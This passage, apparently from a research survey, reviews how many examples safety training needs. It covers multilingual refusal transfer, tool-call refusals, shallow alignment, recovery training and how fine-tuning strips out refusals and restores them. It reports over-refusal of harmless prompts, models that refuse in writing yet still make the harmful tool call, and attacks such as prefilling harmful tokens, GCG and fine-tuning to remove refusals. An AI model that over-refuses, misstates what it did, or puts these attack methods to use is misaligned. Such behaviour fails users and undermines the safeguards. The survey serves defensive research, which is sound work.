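Training on English pairs alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language, but the 70B model still answered 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones unsafely. After training in all 12 languages, those rates were 1.5% and 0.7%.

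Surprisingly, the 8B model was safer with English data alone, possibly because it often switched to English, the language in which it had learned to refuse. The share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, whereas the 70B model almost always answered in the user's language. Answers in English are of little use to people who can't read it.

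The multilingual set was also 12 times larger, so its advantage on the 70B model could come partly from its size. A test on the 8B model controlled for size by training on one language at a time, with 2,889 pairs each. The average unsafe rate across the 12 languages was 2.5% after training in English and 20.8% after training in Latvian. The model trained in English complied with 6.2% of Latvian requests, while the one trained in Latvian complied with 35.0% of English requests. The protection from a given number of examples can therefore vary greatly with their language, and English is a better choice than most.

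A developer who starts from a base model may get worse results, because Meta had already trained the original models to refuse and the new training may have only restored that behavior. The training pairs also contained no harmless requests, and the team's tests of knowledge and fluency would not show whether the models had begun to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested a public model trained on this European dataset and found almost no unsafe answers in nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which the dataset does not cover. Again, this could be excellent transfer or the general refusal seen in the political experiment.

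Supervised fine-tuning has produced less consistent results. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that English-only safety tuning sometimes failed to make models safer in Italian and made some less safe. Tuning in both languages repeatedly did worse than other remedies, so adding examples in the second language does not guarantee an improvement either.

### Training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also built a much larger dataset, starting from 2,000 harmful English prompts in WildGuardMix. They turned the prompts into templates, translated the templates, and filled them in to create harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. Some of the harmful requests mention local groups or events. The full training mix has about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general examples from Olmo 3's instruction data.

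They trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a sample of 400,000 examples in the same proportions, which implies that each model saw roughly 40,000 refusals, or fewer than 1,000 per language on average. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, received the full mix. All three were then trained with DPO on pairs of their own answers. The table shows results on HarmBench requests in 60 languages and on harmless prompts built from the same templates.

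| Model and stage | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, average | False refusals, English | False refusals, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 1.3% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| + multilingual tuning | 1.5% | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.4% |
| + DPO | 0.3% | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.9% | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| + multilingual tuning | 0.7% | 1.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| + DPO | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
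| Apertus 8B Instruct | 5.5% | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% |
| + multilingual tuning | 2.4% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.4% |
| + DPO | 0.9% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% |

Olmo 3 is the clearest example of a model with plenty of safety data but poor language coverage. Its instruction tuning included more than 110,000 safety examples, drawn from largely English datasets. It looks very safe in English, but it gave unsafe answers to 39% of the requests in Korean and 35% in Slovak. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, complying with 13.0% of the original English requests and only 5.3% of the translated ones.

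The new training also reduced unsafe responses in languages it did not include. For Olmo, the average unsafe rate fell from 24.3% to 2.8% in the 43 non-English training languages, and from 15.1% to 3.3% in 16 languages outside the training. The final rates were 2.0% and 2.1% for Llama, and 1.1% and 2.3% for Apertus. A developer therefore doesn't seem to need examples in every language, provided the training covers many.

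However, the averages hide failures in some languages. Olmo's unsafe rate in Amharic, one of the training languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which was not in the training data. A model may have a low unsafe rate before training because it writes the language too poorly to give useful help. Olmo may have become better at answering in Amharic without becoming equally good at refusing, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this.

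False refusals were the main drawback for Olmo. The rate stayed at about 10% in English, but even after DPO it was 12.3% in Spanish, 43.6% in Estonian and 45.1% in Swahili. In Estonian and Swahili, it had been below 1% before the training. The true rates may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. In a separate check on Llama and Apertus, most of the extra false refusals after instruction tuning were partial or hedged answers.

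DPO probably reduced false refusals because most of its pairs taught the models to help. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless requests. The training also lowered scores on grade-school math, from 83.0% to 76.2% for Olmo and from 84.0% to 68.5% for Llama, perhaps because the general data was weaker than the developers' data.

A safety set translated from English would miss some failures that depend on local details. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic terms in requests with local groups or events, keeping the rest of the wording fixed, the models gave unsafe responses at about the same rate, but often to different requests.

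### From written refusals to tool calls

Many models can now use tools by writing commands that other software carries out, for instance to open a web page or send a payment. Ordinary safety examples only show models what to write to the user.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether models also withhold the tool call. They gave three older commercial models a URL and a tool for reading web pages, and in each test asked the model to use the page for one of 296 harmful tasks based on HarmBench. As a control, they asked for a summary of the same page.

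| Model | Tool calls, harmful request | Tool calls, harmless request | Harmful answer after a call, share of all harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 98.6% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 93.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 94.6% | 7.8% |

The first column overstates the danger here, because reading a page does no harm by itself and the models often declined to help afterward. That column would matter more for a tool that sends money or messages, since a refusal after the call would be too late to prevent harm.

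A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still make the tool call in the same turn. Across seven open models, 33.6% of the tool calls on harmful requests came with such a refusal. A scorer that checks only the text would count these cases as refusals.

Nawal and colleagues tested whether chat examples can change this by fine-tuning the seven models on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples involved a tool. The table shows how often the models called the tool.

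| Model | Harmful request, before | Harmful request, after | Harmless request, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, written refusals clearly carried over to tool calls, even though the 80 examples contained no tools. But these models still made the call for 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Granite and Mistral-7B, which had used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests before, stopped using it altogether, and Qwen began to repeat tool-call tokens. Harmless examples with tool calls might prevent such failures, just as harmless lookalikes reduce false refusals in chat. The team did not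 try this, and it trained each model only once.

Fewer tool calls also don't guarantee less harm. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B rarely called the tool, but it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge to 59.5% of the requests. The fine-tuning results cover only tool calls, so they don't show whether the final answers became safer.

### Coverage and count

Some refusals carry over with almost no extra training data, as with the 16 untrained languages, so a developer who needs broader protection doesn't necessarily need a few hundred examples for every topic, language and tool. Extra examples are more useful where refusals fail to carry over. One way to find those gaps is to leave a topic, language or tool out of the safety data, train the model and test it on what was left out. The test should also include harmless requests from the same area, to check whether the model is refusing harmful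 requests specifically or refusing requests in general.

It is still unclear how far broader coverage can make up for having fewer examples. The comparison between English and Latvian shows that the choice of examples matters even when their number is fixed, but the multilingual sets that worked best were also much larger. A more informative experiment would keep the total at, say, 3,000 examples and divide them among one, four or twelve languages. If the sets with more languages did better, a developer could improve coverage by replacing examples instead of adding them.

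## Measurements of where in the answer the training acts

Researchers can compare a tuned model with its base model one token at a time to see where in an answer the training changed the model's behavior. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. This pattern, called shallow alignment, helps explain why a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse plain requests and why those refusals are fragile.

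### Comparing two models token by token

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are at a given position in an answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*<sub>&lt;k</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*, and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. It grows as the tuned model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

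For the invented request for help getting into a neighbor's email account, suppose that only two tokens are possible at each position. At the first position, the base model gives "I" a probability of 5% and "First" 95%, while the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.38. Now suppose that the answer starts with "First". At the second position, the base model gives 1% to "I", which would begin a refusal, and 99% to "open", while the tuned model gives them 3% and 97%. The divergence is 0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99), or about 0.013, which is about 180 times smaller. The tuned model usually refuses, but when its answer starts with "First", it continues almost exactly as the base model would.

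To measure this in real models, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers, which the tuned models would rarely write themselves. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 answer the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, then calculated the divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of those answers. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later.

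Divergence reflects any change in wording, though, including changes unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) describes safety training in which a student model learns from a teacher. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of the tokens on which the two models diverged and 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest was mostly style. Bach and colleagues likewise found that the tokens the base model still favored over the tuned one were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words. A divergence of 0.5 late in an answer may therefore be weak evidence of whether the model would stop helping.

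### A few words are almost enough

Chat models open their refusals in similar ways. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the Llama model 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

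Qi and colleagues tested how much of a refusal depends on this opening. They made base models, which had received no safety training, start their answers with a refusal phrase and then continue freely. The table shows how often the answers to HEx-PHI requests were harmful.

| Model | No set opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
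| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the longest phrase, the base models were almost as safe as the chat models. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful, so some answers not counted as harmful may still have given partial help. But the improvement is far too large for such answers to explain.

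This fits the idea that safety examples mostly select behavior the model learned in pretraining. Since the base model can already continue a refusal, training only has to make a few opening words more likely. This small change greatly reduces the loss on every refusal in the training data, so it is easy to learn.

The data and the training method both favor this solution. Gu and colleagues point out that people usually put the refusal at the start of an answer, and that preference tuning discourages large departures from the original model. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues report that the features that distinguish the better answer in preference data are often concentrated in its early tokens.

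However, starting every answer with a refusal phrase doesn't test whether the model refuses the right requests. The phrase would probably make the base model decline a request for a cake recipe too. Safety examples still have to teach the model which requests to refuse, and disguised requests make that much harder. The test explains why the model needs so little data to learn the wording of a refusal, but it doesn't measure how much data the model needs to learn when to refuse.

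In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked at which words are involved rather than their position. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate safe answers to harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They then calculated how much more probable each token was under this model than under the base model, averaged over all positions, and called the 50 tokens with the largest increases safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma.

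They then changed the probabilities of these tokens in the base model. Raising the probabilities at every step reduced the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens entirely increased it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect. This shows that a small set of tokens can trigger refusals, but the team did not check in this test whether the boosted model still answered harmless requests. Blocking the tokens had a smaller effect than boosting them, which suggests the base model has other ways to avoid giving harmful help.

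### Once an answer has begun to comply

Shallow alignment leaves a weakness that ordinary tests can miss. Qi and colleagues write the probability of a harmful answer *h* as a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the probability of everything after it. In the extreme case, training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never writes the harmful answer by itself, so it would pass any test that simply asks for it. But if an answer begins to comply for any reason, the training does little to stop the model from continuing. In the chat models tested, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as more of a harmful answer was already written.

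Neither common form of safety training does much to correct this. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, those answers almost never have a harmful beginning to recover from.

### Training on recoveries

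As a first remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples. Each combines a harmful request *x*, the beginning of a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*, so the model learns to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. The examples read strangely because a sentence of instructions breaks off into "I cannot fulfill your request", which is partly why ordinary safety data contains nothing like them.

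The loss for this training is

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

where *x′* and *y′* are harmless requests and answers, and *k* is the number of harmful tokens before the refusal. Half the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The weight α was 0.2. The team used only 256 harmful requests, mostly from Anthropic's red-team data. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, with answers from the original model to help preserve its usual behavior.

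Meta has not published its full safety training process, so the team could not add the recoveries to it. Instead, they continued training the finished Llama 2 7B Chat model. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after this further training. The sampling tests varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 harmful tokens already in the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
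| 20 harmful tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also became much higher at later tokens. Recoveries helped even in tests where the model wrote the whole answer itself, although about a fifth of the GCG attacks still worked. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

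The 256 examples greatly improved a model that had already been through Meta's extensive safety training. That training probably included far more than 256 refusals, but few if any that began after harmful text.

### Protecting the first tokens

The team's other remedy adds no safety data. It changes the loss that a developer uses when tuning an already safe model for another task. Such tuning can remove refusals, and the largest changes occur in the first few tokens, so Qi and colleagues designed a loss that keeps those tokens close to the original model:

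$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

The fraction compares a token's current probability with its probability in the original model, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in DPO. β<sub>t</sub> sets how strongly the loss limits changes from the original model's probability at position *t*. The team set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

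At the start of training, this loss changes the weights just as the ordinary loss would. As a training token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, the gradient that raises its probability shrinks. Once a token is ten times as likely, the gradient is about 2% of its usual size if β<sub>t</sub> is 2, and 89% if β<sub>t</sub> is 0.1. With a high β<sub>t</sub> on the opening tokens and a low one on later tokens, the later tokens can adapt to the new task while the opening stays much the same.

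After training on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 88.9% of the test requests under the ordinary loss and 4.6% under the protective one. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The protective loss also helped when the new data was harmless. Training Llama to summarize conversations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4% under the ordinary loss, but only to 3.2% under the protective one. The quality of the summaries was almost the same. On grade-school mathematics, Llama's accuracy was somewhat lower under the protective loss, at 37.4% compared with 41.7% under the ordinary one.

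These results are further evidence that much of the safety behavior depends on the opening tokens. The remedy works only if whoever does the tuning agrees to use it, as a company that tunes models on its customers' data might. Someone with a copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

### Why the later tokens change so little

The ordinary loss includes every token of a refusal, so it is not obvious why training should act mainly on the beginning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on autoregressive consistency, the paper's term for language models' tendency to continue text in the direction already taken.

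Their proof assumes that after some number of tokens, the base model is almost certain of each next token in the training answer, giving it a probability above 1 − ε for some small ε. Near certainty makes a probability hard to change. If a token has probability *p*, its sensitivity to a change in the model's score for it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Lyu and colleagues also assume a limit *C* on how strongly the scores respond to the weights. They then show that at these later positions,

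$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\right\| < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weights would change the next-token probabilities. It is small at late positions, so early positions dominate the first update under both instruction tuning and DPO. The base model's predictions at late positions remain almost certain after that update, so early positions dominate the following updates too.

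In the email example, the base model assigns a low probability to the first word of the refusal, so that word produces a large loss. After "I cannot help with getting into someone else's", the model needs hardly any training to predict "account".

Real answers are much less predictable than the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but the team describes values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. With a probability of 0.5, ε would also be 0.5, and the bound would hardly restrict the gradient. The measurements support a tendency for training to change the start of the answer, but not the theorem's conclusion that it changes almost nothing later.

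The theorem also assumes a limit on the total amount of training. The more updates there are, the smaller each must be, so the weights can move only so far from their starting values. The theorem therefore does not prove that later tokens would stay the same no matter how long a developer trained the model.

Bach and colleagues give a different explanation, which they call gradient concentration. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the parts of the network that process those tokens receive training signals from many terms in the loss, while the last token contributes only to its own prediction. They also argue that the signal weakens as it passes through a longer context. Their argument assumes that a late position is a disadvantage regardless of the token.

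The recovery experiment is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because 256 examples were enough to teach the refusal even though it could begin as many as 100 tokens into the answer. Lyu and colleagues' explanation fits better. After a harmful beginning, the base model assigns a refusal very low probability, so an example of one produces a strong training signal wherever it occurs.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyzes training that scores whole answers for harm, as reinforcement learning often does. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens. Young shows that

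$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\ln P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

so a position contributes to training only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. Suppose that starting with "I" leads to an expected harm of 0.01 and starting with "First" leads to 0.9. The first token then matters a great deal. If every continuation of "I cannot" has an expected harm of 0.01, the tokens after it don't matter, and the training signal there is zero.

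Young calls the point in an answer after which harm is already settled the "harm horizon", and concludes that standard training cannot change later tokens, even with better optimization. Young's remedy is to penalize the model at each position if it fails to start a refusal after a harmful beginning. According to Young's formula, if the base model would start a refusal 1% of the time, a penalty of strength 5 raises this to about 60%. This gives a theoretical reason to expect recovery examples to work.

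The zero-signal result holds exactly only if the first tokens fully determine the harm. If an answer can still switch to refusing after it begins to comply, later tokens retain some signal, though Young shows that it can be weak. The proof also doesn't directly cover instruction tuning, where every token has its own term in the loss.

### Whether more of the same data would help

Young takes the proof to mean that neither more data nor longer training can produce deep alignment under a standard objective. Lyu and colleagues provide the best test of this claim for instruction tuning. They trained three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat on the same 256 harmful requests. The first version learned from plain refusals, and the second from responses that began harmfully and then recovered. The third learned from refusals with harmful text inserted partway through, at whichever of 32 random positions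 made the model most likely to continue the harmful text. The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers after training.

| Further training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 within a refusal | 100 within a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recoveries from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recoveries within a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

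In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training on plain refusals left the model about as vulnerable as before, while training on recoveries for the same set of requests made it much less vulnerable. The benefit therefore almost certainly came from the form of the examples, not merely from extra safety training.

The table also shows that depth is only part of the problem. A model can begin with a refusal and still follow harmful text that appears later, and training on harmful beginnings only partly protects against this. Recovery also worked less well after 100 harmful tokens than after 25. The training examples contained 50, so the protection may depend on how closely an attack resembles them.

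This experiment shows only that 256 more plain refusals didn't help. Thousands more might help, because tokens late in a real answer still receive some training signal. The proofs don't settle this, since their assumptions are too strong for ordinary text, but they give a good reason to expect little benefit.

Other work shows that the same data can have a deeper effect with a different training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied DPO to versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B without their built-in refusals. They rated the difficulty of each preference pair by comparing the model's own answer with the pair's safe and unsafe answers. A pair was easy if the model's answer was already close to the safe one.

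Kumar and colleagues then trained the model in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. After each stage, the newly trained model replaced the reference model π<sub>ref</sub> in the DPO formula. Compared with standard DPO on the same pairs, this lowered harmful responses on unfamiliar benchmarks by 13.6 percentage points and attack success by 16.5 points. They also report that the effect of the training extended beyond the first few tokens. Their method matched standard DPO while using 75% of the data.

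Updating the reference model may be important because DPO discourages the model from moving too far from its reference, so a new reference at each stage allows a larger total change. DPO also uses complete harmful answers as examples of what to avoid, which training on plain refusals does not. The experiment is evidence that a fixed set of safety data can produce more than a shallow effect, but it doesn't show that adding more data would deepen the effect.

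### Signs of harm deep inside an answer

A model's internal activity may indicate that an answer is harmful even while the model keeps writing it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment*, using harmful and harmless conversations from WildChat and WildJailbreak. Every 25 tokens, for up to 500 tokens, they recorded the model's internal activity at the latest token of the answer and at a marker they inserted at that point, which normally marks the start of the model's turn.

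A simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy using the activity at the marker. It was consistently less accurate using the activity at the latest token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference between harmful and harmless conversations became clearer at the marker and less clear at the latest token as the answer grew longer.

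A classifier trained on labeled examples can find information that the model never uses. But the marker also changed what the models wrote, without extra training. The table shows how often the chat version of Gemma 2 9B refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Version | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Trained on recoveries | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Original model with the marker inserted | 90.8% | 79.2% |
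| Original model, stopped by the classifier | 100% | 99.7% |

This result is compatible with shallow alignment because the marker puts the model back at the start of a turn, where it was trained to refuse. The result suggests that the model can detect harm at any point in an answer but has mainly learned to act on it at the beginning. If so, recovery examples only need to teach the model to respond to harm it already detects, which may be why 256 of them can have such a large effect.

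Recovery training protected the model less as the harmful beginning grew longer, and 50 steps of ordinary instruction tuning undid most of the protection. Recovery training also raised false refusals on Llama 2 but not on Gemma, where the rate on XSTest was 12.8%, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

Bach and colleagues found another sign that some effects of safety training persist deep into an answer. As Llama 3.1 8B generated text, they compared its scores for each token with the base model's and penalized the tokens that the base model preferred. With four harmful tokens already in place, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general benchmark scores changed by no more than two points. The differences between the two models late in an answer therefore contain useful information about safety, but they are normally too small to change the answer. The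 method requires running both models at once, which takes a lot of compute.

### Deciding before answering

Training can also spread its effect over more tokens by having the model think about the request before replying. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to assess what the user really wants, write a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. They used reinforcement learning on an equal mix of harmless conversations and ones in which an attacker gradually works up to a harmful request. In one version, they rewarded the model if its final decision matched the conversation's known type (harmful or harmless) and a reply followed.

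Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model given the same instructions but no training. The two diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and became similar again during the reply. The training thus affected more tokens than an ordinary refusal phrase would.

Safety seems to depend mostly on the decision. Removing it but keeping the assessment reduced safety on every test, and the model did worse against human attackers than with no defense at all. Removing the assessment affected safety much less but increased false refusals. Replacing the decision could also make the reply either safer or less safe. The method therefore still has a critical point, but it now comes later, after some reasoning.

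The method worked well against gradual attacks. With the rule-based reward, the average share of safe answers on five tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. But spreading the change over an assessment did not remove the usual trade-off between safety and false refusals, which rose on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a longer-lasting effect in reasoning models. After training with rewards that a program can check, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and answer on safety data, and stayed low on general data. This shows that the models reason differently about safety and don't just change their opening phrase. It does not by itself show that they would recover after starting a harmful answer, since a model can diverge from its base without learning to do that.

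### Newer models and larger amounts of data

Outsiders can't measure divergence for most closed models because they can't obtain the base model's probabilities. They can only test how often such a model refuses after its answer has a harmful beginning. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 25 harmful tokens reduced refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from the same year, was more resistant, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. The team looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it could have missed refusals worded differently. Shallow alignment was therefore still present in 2025, though to different degrees, and none of these studies tests the leading closed models of 2026.

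The measurements also do not show how the divergence at each token changes as a developer adds safety examples. Llama 2 7B Chat is some indirect evidence that a large amount of safety training does not guarantee deep alignment, since its alignment was still shallow after Meta's safety tuning and RLHF.

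## How later fine-tuning removes refusals, and how few examples restore them

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do with them. Some people fine-tune open models to write database queries or summarize conversations, and others do it to remove the refusals. Companies that keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service have a milder version of this problem, because their customers choose the data. In both cases, the original safety examples are enough only if refusals persist through later training that may include no safety examples.

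*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a well-trained chat model's refusals, and that popular harmless datasets also weakened them, though less. Tülu 3's safety scores fell during DPO and RLVR, which suggests that a developer's own later training can also weaken refusals.

### What harmless fine-tuning does

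In a 2026 test, Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 grade-school math problems and then counted its refusals on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts, more than half of them from XSTest. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds, each with a fresh sample of problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, because keyword matching misses many refusals by fine-tuned models.

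| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference | Math accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 95.5% | 19.8% | 75.7 points | 58.2% |
| After ordinary training | 81.0% | 7.3% | 73.7 points | 68.4% |
| After training with half the loss weight on final answers | 85.7% | 10.2% | 75.5 points | 67.4% |

The share of harmful prompts the model did not refuse rose from 4.5% to 19%. But refusals of harmless prompts also fell by almost two thirds, and the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts narrowed by only two percentage points. Most of the change therefore looks like a general drop in refusals. The model's refusals still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before.

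The last row of the table shows a partial remedy that needs no safety data. In these math problems, the final answer makes up only 5% of the training tokens, and the worked solution makes up the rest. Giving the two parts equal weight preserved about a third of the refusals that ordinary training removed, with almost no loss of accuracy. Heimann and Jacob do not expect this to work when the answer is most of the response, as in Alpaca.

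The effect of harmless data on refusals depends heavily on the model and the dataset. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of the harmful prompts after training on the math problems, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca with the same settings. Alpaca consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so this result fits Lu and colleagues' explanation that learning to help with ordinary requests carries over to harmful ones.

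### Repair with one example

Restoring refusals can take very little data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned several chat models on harmful examples, harmless tasks or both, then trained each one on a single refusal. The table shows how often three of the models complied with the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, according to the HarmBench classifier. Each cell gives the rate before and after training on the refusal.

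| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Math problems | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Database queries | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| Conversation summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
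| Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 99.1% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 17.0% | 99.1% → 10.6% |

The repair worked just as well after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, and it hardly affected performance on the new tasks. It also lowered GPT-4.1's compliance from 12.4% to zero, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples. Using more safety examples on the open models made them only slightly safer and noticeably reduced task performance.

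The team chose the example from 256 refusals. Apart from a term that penalizes larger selections, the choice *w* minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harmful}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{original}}\,\|\,\pi_{w}\right)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,\pi_{w}\right)$$

where π<sub>*w*</sub> is the repaired model. The first term keeps its answers to harmful requests close to those of the original model, and the second keeps its answers on the new task close to those of the fine-tuned one. The selected example was a question about bypassing security checks, with a two-sentence refusal. The model trained on it for ten passes.

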